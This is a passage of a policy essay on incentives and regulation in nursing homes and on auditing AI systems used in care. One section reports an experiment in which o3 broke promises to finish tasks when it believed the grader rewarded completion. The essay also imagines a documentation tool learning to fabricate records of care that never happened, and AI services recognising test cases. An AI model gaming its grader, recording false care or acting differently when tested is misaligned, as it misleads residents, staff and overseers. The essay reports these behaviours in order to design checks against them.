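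The financial incentives may have been too small to matter. Burke, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) found in *Size of the Financial Incentives in Medicare's Skilled Nursing Facility Value-Based Purchasing Program* that the median home lost $10,336 in the first three years. They put this at 0.15% of average operating income, which must mean revenue rather than profit, since it implies about $6.9 million per home. For a home with a 2.1% margin, the penalty would be about 7% of profit. The amount also varied so much from year to year that a manager could hardly plan around it. Penn LDI notes that a similar programme for hospitals, with average penalties of more than $160,000, did reduce returns to hospital.

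MedPAC (2021) advised Congress to replace the scheme, partly because homes with many poor or medically complex patients were more likely to lose money and so had a reason to turn such patients away. CMS has kept the scheme but added quality measures. *The Skilled Nursing Facility Value-Based Purchasing (SNF VBP) Program* lists eight measures for fiscal year 2027, and the additions include falls, infections, staffing and staff turnover.

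Bonuses can work elsewhere in care. *Association of the Home Health Value-Based Purchasing Model* (Pozniak, Lammers and colleagues, 2022) found that a Medicare scheme for home nursing agencies in nine states lowered spending while quality improved or stayed about the same. But *Pay for Performance* (Weissert, 2016) reviewed 22 studies in hospitals and nursing homes and found a median improvement of less than 3%. Weissert, who also ran the San Diego trial, still wasn't sure that bonuses were worth their cost. *State Use of Value-Based Payment in Nursing Facilities* (Tyler, Porter and colleagues, 2022) counted 20 states and the District of Columbia that used such schemes, mostly without evaluating them.

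### Paying for staff

Payers can also reward staffing, which is easier to measure than health. Illinois did this in its 2022 reform, which raised staffing after an earlier, unconditional rate increase had failed to. Gandhi, Olenski and colleagues (2024) describe the terms in *Alleviating Worker Shortages Through Targeted Subsidies*. The state calculated how many hours of nursing each home's residents needed. A home that provided 70% of those hours received an extra $9 a day for each Medicaid resident, and the payment rose gradually to $38.68 at 125%. The maximum was about 21% of the average daily rate, far more than most of the quality bonuses.

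The average home added 106 hours of nursing a week, about two and a half full-time jobs. Each dollar from the state produced 86 cents' worth of extra staff time in homes with many Medicaid residents, but only 4 cents' worth in homes with few, which already had plenty of staff and collected the money without hiring. The state could have saved money by paying homes for increasing their staffing rather than for the level they reached, though that would have penalised homes that were already well staffed.

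Gandhi and colleagues found suggestive evidence that residents' health also improved. But *Effects of a New Value-Based Reimbursement System on Expenditures and Care Quality* (Hass, Cooke and Arling, 2019) found no change in quality scores at 348 Minnesota homes after the state increased funding for nursing and other care in 2016, even though the homes spent more on care, particularly on aides, in the first year.

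### Staffing floors in the states

A staffing floor requires every home to provide a minimum number of nursing hours, with no bonus for doing so. It protects residents in the worst homes even if families don't notice problems. But a home may meet the minimum by using the lowest-paid staff whose hours count toward it.

Chen and Grabowski (2014) found in *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes* that state minimums raised nursing hours by 5% on average and reduced severe inspection failings. The minimums also lowered the share of professional nurses and the number of staff outside nursing, whom the rules did not cover. A home that dismisses cleaners to pay for aides may then need the aides to clean.

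The effect of staffing minimums seems to depend on the type of staff they cover. *Do Minimum Quality Standards Improve Quality?*, which covers 1996 to 2005, estimated that requiring another half hour of licensed nursing per resident day raised quality by 25%, mainly in low-quality homes. Minimums for direct-care staff had no significant effect, perhaps because homes found ways around them. County Health Rankings' *State-level minimum nurse staffing requirements for nursing homes* describes the wider evidence as mixed, with improvements on some measures and none on others.

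Werner and her co-authors studied nearly 6,900 homes in 22 states between 2010 and 2023. According to Penn LDI, they found that minimum staffing mandates raised staffing without causing the closures owners often warn about. The mandates added about $273,000 a year to a home's labour costs, but its net patient revenue rose by $546,000.

It is odd that homes' revenue rose under a costly rule, and Werner called the increase a bit of a mystery. States may have raised Medicaid rates at the same time, or homes may have admitted more of the profitable Medicare patients. In either case, a staffing floor without extra funding could turn out worse. LeadingAge's *Health Affairs Staffing Mandates Improve Staffing Minimal Impact on Finances and Closures* points out that homes mostly added practical nurses and aides instead of registered nurses, and may have cut other departments. LeadingAge represents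 providers, but Chen and Grabowski's results support its point about cuts to other departments.

Staffing floors also need enforcement. Skilled Nursing News' *Five States with Toughest Nursing Home Staffing Rules Fail to Improve Care Quality* (2024) reports an investigation that blamed too few inspectors and broad exemptions. Homes must submit their payroll hours, which has given regulators a better enforcement tool. McKnight's reports that the federal health department's inspector general criticised regulators for not using those data to enforce the nurse requirements that already existed.

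### The federal rule and its repeal

In May 2024, CMS set the first national staffing minimum measured in hours. It required 3.48 hours of nursing per resident day, including 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides, and a registered nurse on site at all times. The average home already provided more than 3.48 hours, so the total was aimed at homes well below average. Werner's team projected that the rule could save about 13,000 lives a year, but that figure depends on how strongly staffing affects deaths.

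Critics of the federal staffing rule argued that nursing homes couldn't find or afford the nurses it required. CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025) cites a projected national shortage of 295,800 nurses, worst outside cities, and warns that rural and tribal homes might close even with exemptions. The National Indian Health Board called the rule catastrophic for homes in tribal areas, where a closure can move residents far from their communities.

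Morrissey (2023), in *EPI comments on CMS's proposed rule on minimum staffing standards*, replied that homes were short of workers because they paid too little. The Illinois reform partly supports her argument, because homes there found aides once there was money to pay for them. It is weaker evidence about registered nurses, whom those homes mostly didn't hire. A remote home may need to offer much more than a modest raise to attract a nurse for the night shift.

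The rule never took effect in practice. Two federal courts struck down its main requirements in 2025, one ruling that CMS had exceeded its authority. On July 4, 2025, Congress barred CMS from enforcing them until September 30, 2034. CMS then repealed them, effective February 2, 2026. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said in a statement from the federal health department that "rigid, one-size-fits-all mandates fail patients."

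Congress had already suspended the rule, but without the repeal, the minimums could have come back in October 2034. To restore them now, CMS would have to write a new rule or Congress would have to pass a law such as the one Senator Ron Wyden has proposed. Federal rules again require a registered nurse for eight consecutive hours a day and otherwise "sufficient" staff. State minimums still apply, but 11 of the 22 states in Werner's study had none during the study period.

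### Spending floors and ownership disclosure

Some states instead regulate how homes spend their income. A 2021 New York law requires homes to spend at least 70% of revenue on direct resident care, including 40% on staff who work with residents. New Jersey and Massachusetts have also adopted spending floors.

A spending floor limits how much an owner can take out through rent and management fees. Suppose a home with revenue of $10 million must spend at least $7 million on care. If it spends exactly that much and cuts $104,000 from its night staff, it must spend the money on other care. But if it spends $7.2 million, it can make the same cut and keep the money, because it is still above the floor. An owner could also supply aides through a related staffing agency at a markup, and the markup would count as spending on care.

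There is much less evidence on spending floors than on staffing floors. In Minnesota's reform, spending rose but quality did not, which suggests that spending more on care doesn't always improve it. Owners can fairly object that a spending floor penalises a home that provides equally good care for less, though such a home could use the savings to provide more care.

The federal government has required only reporting on direct care spending. The 2024 rule also told states to report what share of Medicaid payments nursing homes spend on direct care workers, according to Better Care Playbook's *What to Know About Nursing Home Staffing Minimums*. CMS repealed only the staffing requirements, so the reporting duty remains.

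Ownership disclosure is in a weaker position, because in December 2025 CMS indefinitely suspended its deadline for homes to confirm their owners. Disclosure could help regulators trace a home's profits and find other homes with the same owner, but there is little sign that it changes owners' behaviour by itself. In Illinois, payments to related parties more than doubled as a share of spending in the two decades after homes had to start itemising them. The payments might have grown faster without disclosure, but disclosure clearly didn't stop them.

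### Which instruments reached residents

The table compares the instruments by what they changed. "Measure" means the figure that the rule or payment targets.

| Instrument | Did the measure improve? | Did residents do better? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings | Yes, on some scores | Uncertain | Homes can work on the score |
| Inspections | Yes, around the visit | Probably, for a while | Homes can guess the timing |
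| Fines | Unknown | Unknown | Small in most states |
| San Diego bonuses | Yes | Yes, by an uncertain amount | Only 36 homes |
| Medicare readmission penalties | No | No | Small and erratic |
| Illinois staffing payments | Yes | Perhaps | Some homes collect without hiring |
| State staffing floors | Yes, where enforced | On some measures | Homes add the cheapest staff |
| Federal staffing floor | Never tested | Never tested | Courts and Congress stopped it |

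The Medicare scheme's measure was hard to falsify because homes couldn't easily hide a return to hospital, but the scheme still achieved nothing. The typical penalty was too small to pay for the nurses who might have prevented those returns. Minnesota put more money into care, but its quality scores didn't improve either. The San Diego trial avoided both problems by paying homes roughly what the extra care cost and having outside nurses check the results.

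Enforcement explains several of the other differences. The eight-hour nurse rule was already law, but compliance improved only after CMS tied it to star ratings. Gujarat also had strict penalties on paper for dishonest auditors, but the regulator hardly used the audits because it didn't trust them. Tougher penalties would have made little difference there until somebody checked the readings.

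## Monitoring and incentive designs for AI in care

Suppose the hypothetical home puts a sensor under each mattress and halves its night checks, while the payer still pays the same daily rate. If residents are worse off, someone outside the home has to find out, and the owner has to lose more than the change saved. The table lists eight designs that could help.

| Design | Who acts | What they observe | How a provider could game it | Main cost | Evidence |
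|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for outcomes | Courts, insurers | Injuries and deaths | Hold few assets; refuse frail people | Premiums, legal fees | Strong in the laboratory, weak in care |
| Payment that doesn't reward withheld care | Payer | Denials, staff hours | Delay decisions | Some unneeded care | One small care trial, Illinois staffing payments |
| Outcome data from outside the home | Payer, researchers | Deaths, hospital bills, outside nurses' findings | Admit healthier people | Linking records, nurses' time | Good for large groups |
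| Random checks | Auditors whom the payer pays | Residents, payroll, replies to test cases | Recognise the test | Auditors' fees | Strong for factories, indirect for care |
| Protected staff time | Payer | Payroll hours by job | Cut staff before buying the AI | Part of the owner's saving | Indirect |
| Disclosure of objectives and override rules | Regulator, payer | Instructions, targets, overrides | State one aim and pay staff for another | Low | One online experiment |
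| Staged introduction | Regulator, chain | Homes with and without the AI | Start with the best homes | Some homes wait | Sound method, little used |
| Resident's advocate | Relative, official or AI | Records, alerts, the resident's own account | Withhold data | Advocates' time | No trial |

Few of these designs would work alone. A court needs evidence of harm, for example, and outcome data have little effect unless somebody's income depends on them.

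### Liability and payment

In laboratory experiments, liability protected buyers because sellers couldn't escape it. The owner of a care home can avoid much of it by running the home through a company with few assets. To prevent this, a payer could refuse to pay any home without a set amount of malpractice cover. The insurer, which would have to pay claims, would then have a financial reason to check how quickly staff answer alarms at night.

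Vendors should carry part of the liability, since a care home can't repair a faulty sensor. It would be sensible for the vendor to pay when the system misses a fall it was sold to detect, and for the home to pay when nobody answers the alarm. *AI in healthcare*, an article by the law firm Browne Jacobson, reports that a UK taskforce has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. An injured resident there will therefore need a person or company to sue. The taskforce was also preparing a legal statement on liability for harm from AI.

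The payment rule matters most where a contractor decides how much care to approve. Medicare's WISeR pilot pays contractors a share of the savings on requests that are never paid. Suppose a contractor gains $500 from each wrong denial, and independent doctors recheck a random 10% of denials and catch 80% of the mistakes among them. To make wrong denials unprofitable, the penalty for each one caught must exceed 500 ÷ (0.10 × 0.80) = $6,250. But a contractor facing that penalty, and none for wrong approvals, would approve almost everything. A flat fee per decision is better because the contractor gains nothing by denying care, so even a small deduction for wrong denials and wrong approvals gives it a reason to be accurate.

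A flat fee doesn't discourage nursing homes from giving less care, because they keep whatever they save. The payer has to tie part of the rate to staff hours, as Illinois did, or to results that outside nurses check, as the San Diego trial did.

### How many patients it takes to detect harm

The number of patients needed in each of two groups, with and without the AI, is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

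- p₁ is the normal death rate and p₂ is the higher rate.
- 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference.
- 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

In the study by Gupta and colleagues, 18% of patients died during their stay or within 90 days of leaving. An 11% increase would raise that to 19.98%, so:

n = 7.84 × (0.1476 + 0.1599) ÷ 0.0198² ≈ 6,150 patients in each group

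A family sees only one patient. With the extra harm, about 20 of every 100 patients would die instead of 18, so nine in ten of those deaths would have happened anyway. The home's manager can hardly detect the harm any better. The average for-profit home in the study admitted 187 people a year, so it would expect about 34 deaths in a normal year and 37 with the extra harm, but chance alone often moves the count by five. The home would need 33 years of admissions to fill one of the groups.

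Patients in the same home share staff and problems, so statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per home and ρ is the share of the variation in deaths that lies between homes. If ρ is 0.01, which is a guess, the multiplier is 2.86. Each group then needs about 17,600 patients, or a year's admissions at 94 homes.

Pooled data can reach that size. More than 1,500 facilities use the admissions software described earlier, and at 187 admissions a year each, they would take in about 280,000 people annually. Comparing these facilities with an equal number of other homes could reveal a rise in deaths as small as half a percentage point, even with the same allowance for shared staff. Medicare already has the dates of death and the hospital bills. It would still need a list of which AI system each home uses and when it started, which would be cheap to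 collect.

Large numbers don't remove selection, though, so researchers must also track whom each home admits.

Larger effects can be detected with far fewer people. Detecting a drop from 33% to 20% in the share of residents who have serious falls, as in the French trial, takes only about 180 residents per group, so a single chain of homes could run the study. The weakness is that staff usually report the falls, so outside nurses should check at least a sample.

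### How large a penalty must be

An owner who cares only about money will make a hidden staffing cut unless:

penalty > yearly saving ÷ (chance of an audit that year × chance that the audit finds the cut)

The buyout study gives a realistic size for the cut. Nursing assistants' time fell by 0.06 hours per patient per day, and the average home had 108 beds. At 83% occupancy, a home that size has about 90 residents and loses 1,971 hours of nursing assistants' time a year. At the median aide's wage of $20.67 an hour, the home saves about $40,700. The table also includes the $104,000 that the hypothetical home saves by halving its night checks.

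| Chance of catching the cut in a year | Penalty needed for a saving of $40,700 | Penalty needed for a saving of $104,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $814,000 | $2,080,000 |
| 10% | $407,000 | $1,040,000 |
| 25% | $163,000 | $416,000 |
| 50% | $81,000 | $208,000 |

The average federal fine, about $14,000 per home, is far below all of these. Raising fines helps only up to the amount a home can pay. A home with revenue of $6.9 million and a 2.1% margin earns about $145,000 a year. If that is all the payer can collect, the chance of catching the cut must be above 28% to deter it when the saving is the smaller one, and above 72% when it is the larger. Rare audits with large fines therefore won't deter a home with few assets, unless the owner or an insurer has to pay.

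Auditors also make mistakes. Suppose they visit a fifth of homes each year, find 80% of hidden cuts and wrongly accuse 5% of honest homes. Because honest homes also risk the penalty, it deters cuts less effectively and must rise to 40,700 ÷ (0.20 × (0.80 − 0.05)) = $271,000. Each year, one honest home in 100 would be wrongly fined that amount. If a second, independent audit with the same error rates has to confirm the finding, the penalty rises to about $319,000, but only one honest home in 2,000 is wrongly fined each year, so the second visit seems well worth its cost.

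### Random checks and simulated patients

In the Gujarat trial, factory auditors became much more honest when the factories no longer chose or paid them. Similar audits of nursing homes need not be expensive. Assuming a visit costs $5,000, auditing a fifth of the country's 14,742 homes each year would cost about $15 million, an average of $1,000 per home across all homes. Payroll data can reveal simple cuts in staff hours at lower cost, so auditors can concentrate on problems that don't appear in payroll records.

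To test alarms, an auditor could lie on the floor of an empty room with a working sensor at 3 a.m. and time how long someone takes to come. Two auditors in different rooms could test what happens when two alarms go off at once. These tests take aides away from real residents, so auditors should use them sparingly.

Simulated patients work better for auditing software than for auditing care itself, because an auditor can send an invented record to an admissions program or a coverage tool in seconds. The auditor could send two records that are identical except that one patient has dementia, or that Medicaid pays for one and Medicare for the other. The auditor could also give a coverage tool past cases for which independent doctors have agreed how many days the patient needed, though most of the cost is in getting the doctors to agree.

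A dishonest provider could identify likely test questions and answer only those properly, a risk that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes for AI services in general. Test cases in care should therefore resemble ordinary ones and arrive by the same route.

### Saved hours and override rules

When AI saves staff time, a payer can require the home to use some of that time for residents' care. If the home has to use all of it that way, the owner has little reason to buy the system. Suppose the system saves 14 minutes of aide time per resident per day in a home with 83 residents, and the home must use half of that time for care. Each resident gains seven minutes of care a day, and the owner still saves about $73,000 a year in wages. The payer should measure the saving against payroll from well before the purchase, or the owner could cut staff first and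 then promise to keep the remaining staff.

Staff hours should fall only after the home has measured the saving, in case the promised minutes never appear.

Disclosure costs less, and it helped buyers in Erlei's online experiment. But a vendor can honestly say that its scheduling program aims for good care while the home pays managers to stay under budget. Override records are harder to explain away. If managers accept 95% of the program's recommendations to cut staff but only 30% of its recommendations to add staff, the payer can see the bias without the source code. Such records would have revealed Brookdale's cap on staff increases. A payer could require access to the override log and the managers' bonus plan as a condition of the contract, which would be much quicker than waiting for a lawsuit to reveal them.

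### Staged introduction and an advocate for the resident

A care-home chain can introduce an AI system to its homes in random order, the way researchers removed hospital bed alarms, and use the homes still waiting as the comparison. The payer could offer to cover part of the cost if the chain agrees to randomize the order. The payer should count any staff kept on standby during the trial, and keep measuring for a year after it ends in case the homes then remove those staff.

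An advocate would focus on one resident rather than an average. American states already have long-term care ombudsmen, who take up residents' complaints but can't read every resident's records each night. An AI system could do this, and might notice that nobody entered a woman's room between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. although her notes list four checks. It could then tell her daughter or the ombudsman.

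An AI advocate would work only if it received the sensor's records directly rather than through the home, and if the home neither chose nor paid for it. The advocate could still be a poor judge, as some AI buyers were in Erlei and Meub's simulations. A resident may also not want her daughter to know everything. No trial has compared residents with and without such an advocate, so a small one would be useful.

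### When a vendor substitutes a cheaper model

Many AI care products send their requests to a large language model that another company runs. The care home pays the vendor, and the vendor pays the model's provider. Neither buyer can easily tell which model answered, so both are buying a credence good, just as care recipients are.

A provider could charge full price while using a smaller model, or a compressed version of the one it promised. Cai and colleagues found that programs trained to recognise a model by its writing did no better than chance at telling compressed versions from the originals. Detection is even harder when the provider substitutes only some of the answers.

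At least some unofficial resellers seem to substitute other models for the ones they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints (addresses to which software sends its requests) advertised as offering well-known models, and 11 failed an identity check. One model answered 84% of questions on a medical exam correctly through its official service, but about 37% through the resellers. The tests don't prove that anyone meant to deceive, and official services may be much better. But a small care vendor looking for a discount could end up using one of these resellers.

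Methods for detecting when a service substitutes another model for the one it promised are improving quickly. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how surprising each answer would be if the promised model had written it. It adjusts for harmless differences in settings, then counts the answers that still look odd. In 13 of 16 tests, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting that a tenth of the answers came from another model, using 200 requests that cost less than 16 cents. It wrongly flagged services that used the promised model at most 7% of the time.

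In one test, though, the method almost entirely failed to detect an older release of the same model, even when that release produced a quarter of the answers. The auditor also needs a copy of the model the provider promised, so the method can't check models that companies keep private. Cai and colleagues suggest hardware that can certify which model it ran, but providers would have to adopt it.

Vendors also buy most of these models by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, and the provider counts the tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that this pricing gives the provider a reason to overstate the count. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) found that an auditor with access to the model could reliably detect overcounting with about 70 queries. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three auditing methods and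 concluded that audits fail when the audited company supplies the evidence. A home's own fall records have the same weakness. Overcharging should worry residents less than a worse model, because overcharging costs the vendor money, while a worse model may miss an infection.

### Changes after approval

An honest vendor can also change a system after an audit. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes "version drift", in which the provider delivers the same model differently, from "product drift", in which it replaces or withdraws the model. After product drift, the old audit no longer describes the system in use, and nothing in the audit shows that it is out of date.

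Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often models offered through APIs change. Every hour for more than four months, they sent a one-letter prompt to 189 endpoints and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next words. They found 37 suspected changes that the providers had not disclosed. Checking one endpoint hourly costs about 14 cents a year, but only 23% of the endpoints they surveyed return these probabilities. The method also can't distinguish a new model from a harmless hardware change, so auditors can use it only to decide when to look more closely. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for similarly low-cost tests for users without special access.

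In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models and found none that lets outsiders verify that the model in use is the one evaluated in its published safety tests. Six had terms of service that restrict or may discourage independent testing. Abraham and Bucknall propose that a change in a system's abilities, behaviour or components should trigger disclosure or new tests.

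Monitoring of AI in care needs to cover the system's other components and settings as well as its model. A home could raise the threshold at which a bed sensor sounds the alarm without changing the model. Staff would get fewer false alarms, but more residents would lie on the floor unnoticed after a fall. To guard against this, an independent body could keep recordings of real falls, with consent, and replay them through the system after every update or change of settings. About 200 recordings would give an 80% chance of noticing that detection had dropped from 90% to 80%. The body would always have to withhold the recordings from the vendor, which could otherwise tune the system to them.

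### Models trained to please a grader

AI companies improve models partly by training them to get higher scores from an automated grader. A model may learn to do the task well or to produce whatever scores highly, and its answers look the same in either case as long as the grader scores them correctly.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and in the other the preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

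The table shows how often models from one training run of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. These versions had no safety training, so released products may behave better. Nobody has run this experiment on a care system.

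Suppose a company trains a documentation tool on the approval of experienced nurses, who read its notes but never saw the care. Nurses approve of complete, consistent notes, so the tool may learn to write that an aide turned the resident at 2 a.m. when the recording contains no sign of it. More training of this kind would make the notes more convincing. The company needs to score the notes against independent evidence of the care, such as an observer's record of the night.

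A model that seeks high scores may do well in an approval test and worse where nobody is grading it. Telling the model that an inspector will or won't read its output is a weak check, since a capable model may recognise the test. Partly for this reason, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model had learned about the grader. Usually only the developer can do this, so a regulator would have to require it.

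### What the rules require now

American rules mostly cover AI in care through duties that predate it. A nursing home must have "sufficient" staff whether or not it uses sensors. Insurers face more specific limits. In February 2024, CMS told Medicare Advantage plans that a predicted length of stay could not by itself justify ending coverage of nursing home care. Under a California law in force since 2025, only licensed clinicians can decide that care isn't medically necessary. Neither rule prevents an insurer from using a prediction to decide when the clinician reviews the case. The Food and Drug Administration can approve some future changes to AI medical devices in advance, but this doesn't cover ordinary scheduling or billing software, which isn't a medical device.

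The EU's AI Act classes some uses as high-risk, including systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential services and systems that employers use to monitor workers. Companies will have to manage risks, keep logs and provide for human oversight, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Abraham and Bucknall point out that current AI rules often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without saying clearly when a company must disclose them or test again.

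England has the most direct guidance for care providers. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care there, updated *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* in May 2026. CQC applies its existing rules on safety, consent, dignity and governance to AI, and does not approve particular products. It also lists 11 principles for providers. AI may support human decisions but not replace them, providers must monitor its outputs continuously, and people should have a non-digital alternative if they need one. Using AI does not in itself raise or lower a provider's rating. The principles don't specify how many aides a home with sensors needs, and CQC is still working out how to account for AI in its assessments.

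The UK may go further for medical devices. A national commission set up by the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published its recommendations in September 2026. According to the government's announcement, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission wants new AI models to start under close supervision and gain fuller approval once they perform well in practice. It also recommends monitoring throughout a device's life, a public source of safety information and stronger enforcement powers. The government has yet to respond formally.

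HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents to the commission's call for evidence thought the current rules insufficient, though satisfied people are less likely to respond. It also reports the commission's concern that the current framework makes it hard to authorise planned changes in advance. Rota software would probably fall outside the commission's proposals, although it may affect residents more than many devices do.

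### Costs, surveillance and delay

Providers can reasonably object to the cost. If new paperwork costs each home $20,000 a year, a home with an annual profit of $145,000 loses 14% of it, while a large chain can spread much of the work across its homes. If a home closed, its frail residents would have to move. State staffing minimums cost homes far more than that without causing the closures owners had predicted, though the homes' revenue also rose. The payer should still fund the audits and ask small homes for little beyond the records they already keep. Nuffield Trust's *Clear the fog*, on social care in England, warns that a widening quality gap could leave poorer groups with worse care, which could happen if only rich providers can afford to use AI properly.

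Surveillance is a harder problem because much of the evidence comes from bedrooms. A woman who needs help to use the toilet may rather accept a slightly higher risk of falling than be filmed, and she may no longer be able to say so. Aides also have reason to dislike a log of every minute, especially if managers use it to punish individuals. They will then learn to make the log look good, perhaps by entering a room just long enough to register a visit. Reporting results for a whole home would reduce that pressure, as would replacing permanent recording with occasional visits by outside nurses.

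Delay can hurt residents too. If the French trial's result is right, a home with 83 residents that waits a year to install fall detection will have about 11 more residents with a serious fall. Making every home wait for a trial large enough to measure deaths would be wrong. But the French trial didn't test cutting night staff, so a payer could let any home add sensors and require a comparison only from homes that also want to cut staff.
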